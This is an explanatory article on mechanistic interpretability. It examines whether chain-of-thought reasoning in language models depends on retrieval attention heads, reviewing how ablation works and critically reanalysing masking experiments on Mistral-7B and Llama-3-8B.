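# Does chain-of-thought reasoning depend on attention heads that retrieve from the context? The evidence from ablation studies

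## Attention heads, chain of thought and what an ablation can show

A chain of thought (CoT) is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a language model writes before its final answer. On problems that take several steps, such as school arithmetic word problems, a model often gets the answer right only if it writes out the steps first. Each step uses something already in the text, such as a number from the question or an earlier result. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, attention heads are the parts that carry information from one place in the text to another. A model has hundreds or thousands of them, and some researchers hold that a few per cent, which they call retrieval heads, do most of the copying from the context. To find out whether step-by-step reasoning depends on retrieval heads, experimenters switch them off while the model runs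 (a procedure known as ablation, or masking) and see how the answers change.

### How a head moves information

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its output one token at a time. At each token position, it keeps a long vector of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. This vector starts as a numerical code for the token, and each layer of the network reads from it and adds a result back. Each layer has a set of parallel attention heads and a feed-forward network.

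The standard design of a head comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. From the residual stream $x_j$ at each position $j$, the head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The query works like a search term, the key like the label that a search term can match, and the value is the content that the head will pass on. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$, and divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$. These scores are the attention logits. A softmax then turns them into positive weights that sum to one:

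$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

The exponential turns small differences between logits into large differences between weights. If three earlier tokens have logits of 4, 1 and 0, their weights are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the head passes on little besides the value of the token with the largest weight. Researchers say the head "attends to" that token.

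Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The feed-forward network, as Vaswani and colleagues designed it, processes each position separately and identically. Elhage and colleagues make the same point with a transformer that has no attention layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". Earlier text, including all of the written reasoning except its most recent token, can therefore influence the next token only through attention heads.

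### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the method its name. Earlier prompts had included a few solved problems as pairs of question and answer, and Wei and colleagues inserted the reasoning between the two. In one of their examples, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved problem in its prompt gave only the answer. When that solved problem included its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. In 2022 the benefit appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters, and on one-step problems it was tiny or negative. An instruction such as "Let's think step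 by step" can also prompt a chain of thought without worked examples, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes.

Two of the control experiments in that paper examine how the steps help. In one, the prompt led the model to write a row of dots, as long as the equation it needed, in place of reasoning. Accuracy stayed about where it was without CoT, so extra tokens alone did not account for the gain. In the other, the model gave its reasoning after the answer, and accuracy again stayed near the baseline. A transformer of this kind blocks attention to later positions, so the answer could not draw on reasoning that came after it. The worked examples in the prompt still contained reasoning, but the gain depended on the model's own steps being available when it produced the answer.

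CoT therefore needs attention in any transformer, whatever the model learned in training. With every head disabled, the model could not read the question either. The architecture does not determine whether the copying depends on a small set of heads that an experimenter can identify in advance. If it does, removing those heads should ruin the reasoning, while removing the same number of other heads should not. The copying could instead be spread over most of the model, or different heads could do it in different problems.

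"Retrieval" also covers several things. During a chain of thought a head may carry information forward from any of four places:

- the question, as when the model writes the 6 in "3 + 6" because the cafeteria bought 6 apples;
- a document supplied with the question, such as a news article or an encyclopaedia entry;
- worked examples in the prompt, which show the form that a solution should take;
- the model's own earlier steps, as when the 3 in "3 + 6" comes from the subtraction just before.

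Of these, only the model's own steps are specific to chain of thought (CoT). A head that reads numbers off the question also helps the model answer directly. If masking some heads damages reasoning, the cause may therefore be that the model can no longer retrieve information from the question, which would be little evidence about CoT in particular. Experimenters call a test open-book when the prompt includes the source text, and closed-book when it doesn't and the model must rely on facts stored in its weights. Even a closed-book test requires retrieval from the context, which still contains the question and, with CoT, the earlier steps.

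### Induction heads and retrieval heads

The first copying heads that researchers understood in detail were induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers with two attention layers. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". It relies on a head in the first layer that copies some information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also contains information about "cat". In the second layer, the induction head's query at the latest "cat" therefore matches the key at "sat", and the head copies information about "sat" to the latest position.

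*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads in a way that doesn't require tracing the circuit. The test gives a model a random sequence of tokens and then repeats it. On that text, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching), and its output raises the model's score for the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help the model predict them. The paper argues that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to work from. Its evidence is causal for small models, where ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but mostly correlational for large ones. Larger models certainly have such heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential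 Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measured how much attention each head in Llama-3-8B gives to the token that prefix matching would pick out. About 3% of the heads, or some 30 of 1,024, averaged 0.3 or more, and a few reached 0.98.

The concept of retrieval heads comes from work on long documents. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identified them with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to answer a question about a short sentence (the needle) placed somewhere in a long, unrelated text (the haystack). One needle described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. The researchers checked that the model could not answer the question from memory, so a correct answer must come from the context.

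While the model writes its answer, they record where each head's attention is highest. The head "copies" a token if that token belongs to the needle and if the head's single highest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle at the moment the model produces it. If $k$ is the needle and $g_h$ the set of needle tokens that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

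Suppose the whole needle is the ten-word phrase "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", with each word treated as one token for simplicity, and the model repeats it correctly. One head's attention is highest on "sandwich" as the model writes "sandwich", and the same is true for "Dolores", "Park" and "sunny". Its attention peaks elsewhere for the other six words, so its score in this test is 4/10, or 0.4. A head that puts its second-highest weight on the right word every time scores zero. Every head also scores zero if the model writes about the beach instead.

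Wu and colleagues used three sets of question, needle and haystack. They ran each set at 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle at 10 depths from beginning to end, for a total of 600 tests per model. A head's final score is its average over these tests, and it counts as a retrieval head if that score exceeds 0.1. The head in the example would qualify if it scored 0.4 in 180 tests and zero in the other 420, for an average of 0.12. In the models they examined, which came from four families and mostly had between 6 and 34 billion parameters, about 3% to 6% of heads qualified. Between 45% and 73% never copied a needle token, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5. The ranking of heads stabilized after a small number of tests, and in Mistral-7B, testing with ten needles identified the same heads as testing with a hundred. Models fine-tuned for chat or for longer texts kept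 largely the same retrieval heads.

A head that copies one token out of ten in every test gets the same average score, 0.1, as one that copies the whole needle in a tenth of the tests, so the researchers also report how often a head copies at least one token. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained on long texts, 12 heads did so in every test. The others copied tokens only with certain contents.

The score has two limits that affect every experiment that uses it. First, it measures where a head attends but not what the head adds to the residual stream. An induction head, by definition, must also push the model towards the copied token through its output. A head could attend to "sandwich" at the right moment and contribute nothing. Second, the score does not distinguish retrieval from induction. Once the model has written "eat a", an induction head will find "eat a" in the needle and attend to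 "sandwich", and each such match counts as a copy. The model needs more than induction only at the start of the answer, where there is no repeated phrase to continue. Wu and colleagues distinguish their work from research on induction heads by the size of the models and the kind of task, which leaves open how many heads are both retrieval heads and induction heads.

The evidence that these heads affect the model's output therefore comes from disabling them. When the researchers masked the top 20 retrieval heads in the long-text Llama model, accuracy on the needle test was 63.6%, compared with 94.7% when they masked 20 random heads. They then masked heads in Mistral-7B as it solved GSM8K problems with written steps, and masking retrieval heads again reduced accuracy more than masking random ones. This second finding started the debate about CoT.

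### Ways to disable a head

The simplest method is to set the head's output to zero. In Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, whose procedure ranks heads by retrieval score and masks the top of the list, each head gets a multiplier $m_h$ that is 0 for a masked head and 1 for any other, and the attention layer computes

$$\text{Concat}(m_1 \cdot \text{head}_1, \dots, m_H \cdot \text{head}_H)\, W_O$$

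To ablate a single head by zeroing, the zeros have to go in before the layer's output matrix. The matrix mixes the heads together, so a slice of the layer's final output doesn't belong to any one head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed such slices by mistake and measured how this changed the results. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the effects of zeroing after the matrix had almost no correlation with the effects of zeroing before it (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

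Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many inputs. The output can be split into a constant part and a part that varies with the input, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for heads in reasoning models. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the part that varies. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that adds the value 100 to the residual stream whatever the text is. The head carries no information, but zeroing it could still severely degrade the model's performance because later layers have adapted to the 100. Replacing the output with its mean changes nothing. A related method, resample ablation, substitutes the head's output on another, randomly chosen input.

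An experimenter can also intervene earlier, at the attention logits. Setting a logit to minus infinity makes the softmax give that position a weight of exactly zero, which is how Vaswani and colleagues hid later tokens. The same method can block a single connection, such as the one between the answer and an earlier reasoning step, without disabling the whole head. But the remaining weights must still sum to one, so they grow. In the example with logits of 4, 1 and 0, blocking the top token raises the other two from 4.7% and 1.7% to 73% and 27%. The head still writes to the residual stream, but the content now comes from tokens that previously had little weight. This intervention therefore tests the combined effect of removing a connection and adding misplaced content, and its results are not interchangeable with those of zeroing the output.

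### Why the damage can mislead

All these methods can make a head look more important than it is. A model's later layers are trained on the outputs its heads normally produce, and an ablation may give those layers inputs that never occurred in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can lower performance. The first is deletion, in which the model loses information that the head supplied. This is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. The second is what they call spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads the rest of the network, either by making one input look like another or by conflicting with information from other parts of the model.

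To estimate how much of the damage is deletion, they replace a component's output with the constant that hurts the model least. This constant carries no more information about the input than zero does, so any extra damage from zeroing must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median component, counting both attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the best constant caused 11.1% of the loss that zeroing caused and 33.0% of the loss that mean ablation caused. Roughly nine tenths of the typical zeroing effect on that task was therefore spoofing. The result covers one small model and one narrow task, and the ratio may well differ for copying heads in a larger model. Still, most of the drop in a zeroing experiment could come from the zeros themselves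 rather than from the missing information, and *Thinking Sparks!* accordingly treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal".

Other mechanisms bias the measurement in the opposite direction. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which disabling one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied single heads in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of its training data and found such repair for many heads in later layers, though a small but noticeable effect on the output remained. Retrieval heads also seem to compensate for one another. Wu and colleagues report that when only some of them are masked, a model may retrieve part of the information, such as the sandwich but not the park. Compensation makes null results harder to interpret. When Michel and colleagues removed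 the 144 heads of the model BERT one at a time in 2019, most made little difference, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Some of those heads may have been idle, while others may have been compensated for, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two cases. Experimenters who study retrieval therefore mask heads in groups and report results for several values of K, the number of heads masked from the top of the ranking. Masking more heads leaves fewer that can compensate, but it also pushes the model further from any state that occurred in training.

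### Random heads, excess loss and the floor

Masking any 50 heads may disrupt a model, so the usual guard against overstating an effect is a random-head control, in which the experimenter masks K heads chosen at random and runs the same test. If the retrieval heads matter because of what they do, masking them should reduce accuracy more than masking random heads does. The excess loss is the accuracy with K random heads masked minus the accuracy with the top K selected heads masked. In the needle test with 20 heads masked, it was 94.7 − 63.6 = 31.1 points.

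Excess loss is informative only if the score has room to fall. A hypothetical model that solves 60% of a set of maths problems with written steps, but 5% when it must answer directly, can lose at most 5 percentage points on direct answers.

| Invented example | No heads masked | 50 random heads masked | Top 50 retrieval heads masked | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With written steps | 60% | 45% | 20% | 25 points |
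| Answer only | 5% | 4% | 2% | 2 points |

The made-up excess losses of 25 points with steps and 2 without are compatible with retrieval heads that matter about equally in both conditions. Random masking leaves the model only 4 points of accuracy when it answers without steps, so masking the retrieval heads could not produce an excess loss above 4 points, even if the model then got every answer wrong. This is a floor effect. As a share of the accuracy that survives random masking, the excess loss is 56% with steps (25 of 45) and 50% without (2 of 4). To show that the damage is specific to CoT, an experiment needs a task on which the model also does reasonably well without it, or a finer measure than accuracy.

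Huang also studied GPT-2 small, but with a finer measure and stricter controls. The model got 99.5% of the items right on a simple copying task and 0.0% on arithmetic, so its arithmetic accuracy could not fall any further. The log-probability of the correct answer still changed on both tasks. Huang used half of the examples to select the five heads whose removal hurt copying most, then tested them on the other half against 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected five. The layer-matched sets were needed because removing heads from some layers is more disruptive, whatever the heads' function. On the held-out half, removing the selected heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched sets.

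Most ablation studies would treat that result as settling the matter. But removing the same five heads also hurt arithmetic, a task they weren't selected for. The harm to copying exceeded the harm to arithmetic by 0.139, and 7.8% of random sets would be expected to show a gap at least that large by chance. In a larger rerun, that share rose to 27.4%. In the smaller DistilGPT2, however, the heads did pass this test of specificity. A set of heads can therefore beat every random control on the task of interest even when much of its effect comes from general disruption. To distinguish a specific effect from general disruption, a study needs a second task on which performance has room to fall.

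## The first test, on Mistral-7B with and without reasoning steps

The claim that chain of thought depends on retrieval heads comes from the paper that introduced those heads. Wu and colleagues released the first version in April 2024, and its experiment on reasoning took up one paragraph, a six-panel chart and a figure with two wrong answers. Masking retrieval heads hurt answers with written reasoning steps but hardly changed direct answers, "presumably" because those draw on knowledge stored in the feed-forward layers. They left closer study to future research. Wu and colleagues made a stronger claim in the version they presented at the ICLR conference in April 2025, that retrieval heads play a crucial role in carrying intermediate results from one reasoning step to the next.

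### The model, the benchmarks and the masking

The experiment used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which the researchers chose because it was a popular, strong open model that could take in 32,000 tokens. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model's first version in October 2023, before developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before they answer. The results may not hold for those later models.

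Wu and colleagues used three benchmarks. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that require several steps of arithmetic on numbers from the question. MMLU contains four-option exam questions from dozens of subjects and mainly tests a model's recall. MuSiQue contains multi-hop questions, which require a model to chain several facts together. For instance, a model has to work out who founded a company before it can say where the founder was born. MuSiQue answers are scored by F1, which measures how much their wording overlaps with that of the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

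The researchers tested the model on each benchmark with two prompts, one asking for the answer alone and one asking for CoT reasoning. With each prompt, they tested the intact model, then tested it again after masking the 50 or 100 heads with the highest retrieval scores and, for comparison, after masking 50 or 100 random heads.

Mistral 7B has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), so masking 50 or 100 removes about 5% or 10% of them. The 3% to 6% of heads that pass the paper's threshold for retrieval heads would number roughly 31 to 61 in a model of this size. Masking the top 50 is the cleaner test of the claim because they are close to the full set of retrieval heads, while the top 100 must include about 40 to 70 heads that fall below the threshold and copy only occasionally.

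The method of masking matters too. The paper's code, which the GitHub user nightdessert (2024) released as *Retrieval Head*, disables a head in the needle test either in the attention matrix or by masking its query. If masking the query means setting it to zero, every dot product with a key becomes zero. The softmax then gives equal weight to every position the head can attend to, and the head adds an average of their values to the residual stream. Some of the damage might come from this average rather than from the missing information. Masking random heads in the same way would also add averages, but these might not be equally harmful.

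### The scores

The table gives the scores from all six panels. A negative excess loss means that random masking did more harm than masking retrieval heads.

| Benchmark and prompt | No heads masked | 50 random | 50 retrieval | Excess loss, K = 50 | 100 random | 100 retrieval | Excess loss, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with CoT (%) | 45.1 | 34.4 | 22.1 | 12.3 | 21.3 | 2.0 | 19.3 |
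| GSM8K, answer only (%) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU, with CoT (%) | 43.6 | 37.6 | 26.1 | 11.5 | 29.3 | 24.8 | 4.5 |
| MMLU, answer only (%) | 57.0 | 55.6 | 57.2 | −1.6 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| MuSiQue, with CoT (F1) | 11.4 | 14.2 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 11.3 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| MuSiQue, answer only (F1) | 17.2 | 14.9 | 16.0 | −1.1 | 12.5 | 14.6 | −2.1 |

GSM8K with CoT provides the best evidence for the claim. With 100 retrieval heads masked, the model solved 2.0% of the problems, slightly fewer than the intact model solved without writing any steps, so masking removed the whole benefit of the chain of thought. Wu and colleagues don't say how many problems they used, but if they used the full test set of 1,319, the gap of 12.3 points at K = 50 has a standard error of under 2 points, and the choice of problems can't explain it.

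On MMLU, the excess loss with CoT shrinks from 11.5 points to 4.5 as the number of masked heads doubles from 50 to 100, because retrieval masking had already reduced the model almost to guessing. Guessing among four options gets about 25%, and masking 50 retrieval heads brought accuracy down to 26.1%. Masking 50 more could barely lower it further, while random masking still could. The K = 50 result is therefore the informative one, with random masking leaving the model 12.6 points above guessing and retrieval masking leaving it 1.1 points above.

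The MuSiQue result with CoT is much weaker evidence than its excess loss of 4.9 points suggests. Masking 50 random heads raised the score from 11.4 to 14.2. Removing random heads is unlikely to make a model better at multi-hop questions, so this 2.8-point rise is probably noise, and it accounts for more than half of the excess loss. Masking 50 retrieval heads lowered the intact model's score by 2.1 points, which is less than the apparent noise, and masking 100 lowered it by 1.5. The MuSiQue result doesn't support the claim, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because the intact model scored so low.

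### Where chain of thought made the model worse

CoT helped the intact model on only one of the three benchmarks. Wu and colleagues say that CoT substantially improves performance on MuSiQue, but in their run it lowered the score from 17.2 to 11.4. They expected little benefit on MMLU, and there it lowered the score by 13.4 points.

That is a surprisingly large loss. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared the two kinds of prompt on 14 models and found almost identical accuracy on MMLU unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. The direct score of 57.0% looks normal, since Jiang and colleagues reported 60.1% for the base model, so the problem seems to be in the CoT runs. Perhaps the prompt didn't suit this model, or the scoring missed some answers at the end of long responses.

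The drop in MMLU accuracy from 43.6% to 26.1% when the heads were masked isn't evidence about why CoT helps, because CoT didn't help on MMLU. Masking made a procedure that was already working poorly work worse, whereas on GSM8K it took away an ability that the written steps had given the model. The heads may still have been necessary for writing a coherent argument about the MMLU questions.

### Two failed word problems

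To explain the collapse on GSM8K, Wu and colleagues print two solutions that the model wrote with its top 100 retrieval heads masked.

In one problem, Mishka buys three pairs of shorts at $16.50, three pairs of pants at $22.50 and three pairs of shoes at $42. The correct total is $49.50 + $67.50 + $126, or $243. The model went wrong in several ways:

- It read the price of the shorts correctly but multiplied it wrongly, giving 3 × 16.5 as $59.10.
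- It wrote that the pants cost "the same" and then used $22, which is neither the price of the shorts nor quite the price of the pants.
- It left out the shoes.
- It added $59 and $66 to get $125.

The model's solution leaves out two facts from the question, the 50 cents in the price of the pants and the entire purchase of shoes. The researchers say that the model made up values for the pants and the shoes, but the printed solution contains no price for the shoes. Omitting the shoes accounts for most of the error, since they should have cost $126.

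The last line of the solution doesn't fit well with the idea that these heads carry intermediate results forward. To write 59 + 66, the model had to retrieve two numbers from its own earlier steps. With the top 100 retrieval heads disabled, it still copied both correctly, except that it dropped ten cents from one. It could reuse its own incorrect results even though it lost track of information in the question. The multiplication error is a different kind of failure, because the model had copied both factors correctly.

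In the other problem, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, which makes 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. The model began by writing that he runs 3 times a week, but then computed 6 sessions × 1 sprint × 60 metres = 360 metres. It kept the 60 metres but changed the number of sprints per session from 3 to 1. The 6 is harder to explain, because the correct number of sessions appeared in both the question and the model's own first step. It is the only error in the two examples that could plausibly come from a failure to retrieve from the model's own reasoning, though a failure to retrieve from the question would explain it equally well.

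Wu and colleagues present these as common failures, and they fit the description of a model that overlooks conditions in the question. But the examples don't show how often each kind of failure occurred. The paper also prints no solutions from the test with 100 random heads masked, in which the model got almost four in five problems wrong too. Without those solutions, a reader can't tell whether losing facts from the question is typical of missing retrieval heads or of a damaged model in general.

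### Do direct answers really not need these heads?

Wu and colleagues infer from the three answer-only panels that direct answers rely mainly on knowledge stored in the model's weights. The panels differ greatly in how much evidence they provide on this.

The GSM8K scores without CoT are very weak evidence, because the intact model solved only 2.5% of the problems and ablation had little room to lower its score. This floor effect explains the flat scores better than the inference does. The inference is also implausible for this benchmark, because a model has to get numbers such as the price of Mishka's shorts from the prompt, whether or not it writes out its steps.

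Expressing the losses as proportions doesn't fix the comparison. At K = 50, the excess loss was 36% of the score that survived random masking, both with CoT (12.3 of 34.4) and without it (1.0 of 2.8). The match is probably luck, since a loss of 1.0 point would be only about 13 problems on the full test set. At K = 100, the proportions differ, at 91% with CoT and zero without. A 91% loss would have left about 0.2% of the direct answers correct, but 2.3% were correct. Some of those may have been lucky guesses at small whole numbers, though, which masking doesn't prevent.

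MMLU is a fair test because the intact model scored 57.0% on direct answers, 32 points above guessing, so its score had plenty of room to fall. The model scored 57.2% with 50 retrieval heads masked and 54.0% with 100 masked, and the latter is practically the same as its score with 100 random heads masked. The null result here is therefore real. It also shows that the masked model had not simply broken down, since it could still read a question with four options and choose between them.

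Direct answers on MMLU may still need retrieval, because the model has to read the question through its attention heads. The retrieval score picks out heads that copy words literally, and answering with a single letter requires almost no copying. Other heads may pass on the meaning of the question. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) masked the 50 heads with the highest copying scores in Qwen3-8B, a newer model. The model kept over 70% of its performance on questions whose answers don't repeat the wording of the text. When they masked 50 heads selected for what each one writes, performance on those questions fell to zero.

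On MuSiQue, masking random heads hurt direct answers slightly more than masking retrieval heads did. The meaning of this result depends on whether the prompt contained the paragraphs that hold the answers, which Wu and colleagues don't say. Their explanation relies on stored knowledge, which suggests that it didn't. If so, the model could retrieve only from the question, and the test could not have shown much need for retrieval heads. A later experiment on Llama-3-8B also ran multi-hop questions with the source text.

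The same paper's section on extractive question answering contains a better test of direct answers. The researchers took paragraphs from recent news articles, had GPT-4 write a question and answer for each, and asked Mistral the questions with the article in the prompt. Because the news was recent, the answers could not have been in the model's training data. The task requires only a short answer from the text, with no reasoning steps.

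The intact model had an F1 score of 55.7. The score fell to 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads masked and 32.3 with 100 masked, compared with 56.7 and 55.4 when the same numbers of random heads were masked. The paper's "reductions of 9.2% and 23.1%" are the differences between the random-head and retrieval-head scores, in F1 points. One of the invented passages in the paper's appendix describes cliffs known for their crimson colour at sunset and for rare flowers. Asked what the cliffs are famous for, the model with 100 random heads masked mentioned the crimson colour. With 100 retrieval heads masked, it answered that people harvest the red flowers for healing potions, a detail that isn't in the passage.

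So direct answers do need these heads when the information has to come from the text. At K = 100, the excess loss on the news questions was 23.1 points, compared with 19.3 on GSM8K with CoT, although it was a smaller share of the score left after random masking (42% against 91%). The contrast between MMLU and the news questions, both answered without reasoning steps, suggests that whether a model needs its retrieval heads depends on where the information comes from. Wu and colleagues come close to this reading in their conclusion, where they name both extractive question answering and CoT as tasks that require precise recall of the input.

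### The damage from random heads

Masking random heads barely affected Mistral and the other models on the needle test and the news questions, but it did far more harm to written reasoning. On GSM8K with CoT, masking 50 random heads lowered the score by 10.7 points, and masking 100 lowered it by 23.8. These losses are 47% and 55% of those from masking the same number of retrieval heads. About half of the headline effect would therefore have occurred whichever heads were masked. The paper's discussion of the CoT results doesn't mention this.

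The same fragility appears on MMLU, where the questions were identical for both prompts. Masking 100 random heads lowered the score by 2.8 points when the model answered directly and by 14.3 when it reasoned first. A longer answer gives a model with masked heads more chances to make a mistake, and an early mistake can carry through the rest of the answer. Answer length may therefore explain part of the difference between the two prompts, a problem that also affects later studies with longer responses.

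The size of the random effect is also uncertain, because Wu and colleagues don't say how many random sets they drew, which could matter a great deal. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed the heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B one at a time while the model solved GSM8K problems with CoT. Removing most heads made little or no difference, but removing certain ones lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points. Groups of heads in that model share the same keys and values, and heads in the same group tended to have similar effects.

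Mistral 7B also shares keys and values among groups of four heads. Nobody has shown that it contains a group as critical as those in Qwen3-8B. If it did, a random set of 100 heads would include at least one of the four about a third of the time, and the control score would depend heavily on which heads were drawn. The list of retrieval heads could also include a critical head, and much of the damage on GSM8K might then come from one or two heads and have little to do with copying. Repeating the control with many random sets would show how much its score varies, and masking the retrieval heads in smaller groups would show whether a few of them cause all the damage.

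### What survives

The two most reliable results are both at K = 50. On GSM8K with CoT, masking retrieval heads lowered the score by 12.3 points more than masking random ones, and neither score was near the floor. On MMLU, masking the same heads made a difference of 11.5 points when the model wrote out its reasoning and none when it didn't, and both scores could have fallen further. Subject to the doubt about the number of random draws, these results support the claim that Mistral's written reasoning depends on its copying heads more than on an average set of heads. General disruption alone would not produce this pattern, unless the top 50 happened to include a few unusually critical heads.

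There is little evidence for the ICLR version's stronger claim, about intermediate results. A low score could mean that the model can't read its own steps or that it can't read the question, and one of the two printed solutions shows the model reusing its own results. The experiment also doesn't show that retrieval heads matter only, or even mainly, for CoT. The news questions suggest otherwise for the same model. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) also suggests otherwise, for a newer model that handles images and text. Masking retrieval heads in that model lowered scores by an average of 24.3 points for direct answers and 38.8 for answers with CoT.

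Wu and colleagues masked each head throughout the response, so the head lost access to the question and the earlier steps at the same time. To separate the effects of these two losses, an experimenter would have to block the heads' attention to one source but not the other, or find a task in which the needed facts appear only in the model's own steps.

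## Multi-hop questions with and without the source text

The Mistral experiment did not show whether retrieval heads help chain of thought by retrieving from the question and its documents or from the model's own earlier steps. An appendix to *DeCoRe* partly addresses this. Gema and colleagues masked heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct while it answered multi-hop questions, with and without the source text in the prompt, and with and without chain of thought. When the prompt contained the source text, masking retrieval heads hurt performance more than masking random heads, whether or not the model used chain of thought. Without the source text, it made almost no difference which heads were masked.

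### The questions and the prompts

The questions come from MuSiQue, the benchmark on which Mistral had scored too low for its results to show much. In *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), each question combines two to four simpler ones. One two-hop question asks where the crying stone is in the country where Raphael Tuju is a citizen. The model has to work out that Tuju is a citizen of Kenya, and then that Kenya's crying stone is along the highway towards Kisumu. In the format that Gema and colleagues used, the chain of thought states each fact in its own sentence and then gives the answer. To begin the second sentence, the model has to repeat "Kenya" from the first.

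This question is also flawed because it can be answered from the passage about the stone without the first hop, so Gema and colleagues dropped it from the worked examples in their prompt. Trivedi and colleagues had tried to exclude such shortcuts by combining only questions in which one step relies on the answer to another. They largely succeeded, since a model that handles only single hops scored 30 F1 points lower than on earlier benchmarks, but a few shortcuts evidently remain.

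According to *ConRAG* (2026), each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs, one for each hop and the rest distractors. *ConRAG* also reports that the validation set has 2,417 answerable questions, about half of them two-hop. The scores in the *DeCoRe* appendix are consistent with a set of that size. If *DeCoRe* used a set of that size, the standard error from sampling the questions is about 1 percentage point for a score near 50% and about 0.7 points for a score near 14%.

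The direct and CoT prompts each contained 17 worked examples. A response counted as correct if any part of it exactly matched an accepted answer, which is lenient for long responses. Gema and colleagues masked 10 to 100 heads, in steps of 10. They repeated the random control to report a standard deviation, which Wu and colleagues had not done for Mistral. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the standard deviation after each random-head score.

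| Prompt | No heads masked | 10 retrieval | 10 random | 50 retrieval | 50 random | 100 retrieval | 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-book, with CoT | 69.84 | 59.87 | 69.70 ± 1.81 | 47.37 | 64.87 ± 2.34 | 23.34 | 44.79 ± 9.19 |
| Open-book, answer only | 58.83 | 51.47 | 59.25 ± 0.53 | 46.67 | 55.65 ± 3.12 | 38.85 | 48.34 ± 5.71 |
| Closed-book, with CoT | 14.61 | 14.56 | 14.63 ± 0.35 | 13.24 | 12.84 ± 1.10 | 7.32 | 7.43 ± 2.04 |
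| Closed-book, answer only | 7.41 | 6.99 | 7.09 ± 0.24 | 6.29 | 6.08 ± 0.41 | 5.63 | 5.25 ± 0.46 |

The excess losses, in percentage points, are as follows:

| Prompt | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-book, with CoT | 9.8 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Open-book, answer only | 7.8 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Closed-book, with CoT | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Closed-book, answer only | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

### Direct answers suffer too

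Llama's direct answers on open-book MuSiQue scored 58.83% before masking, high enough for a substantial drop to be possible, unlike Mistral's direct answers on GSM8K. Masking 10 retrieval heads lowered the score by more than 7 points, while masking 10 random heads did not lower it. In relative terms, masking 10 retrieval heads gave a score 13% lower than masking 10 random heads for direct answers, and 14% lower with CoT. The ten strongest retrieval heads therefore mattered about equally with and without CoT.

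The same paper has an even clearer case on NQ-Swap, a benchmark that involves no written reasoning. Each NQ-Swap passage has its correct answer replaced with another name, so a model that answers from memory gets the question wrong. One passage credits a fictitious Addie Horton, instead of the baseball player Ozzie Smith, with the most Gold Glove awards at shortstop. The intact Llama model answered Horton, but with 10 retrieval heads masked it answered Luis Aparicio, another player in the passage. Over the whole benchmark, masking those 10 heads lowered the score from 60.6% to 42.9%, while masking 10 random heads gave a score of 61.4%.

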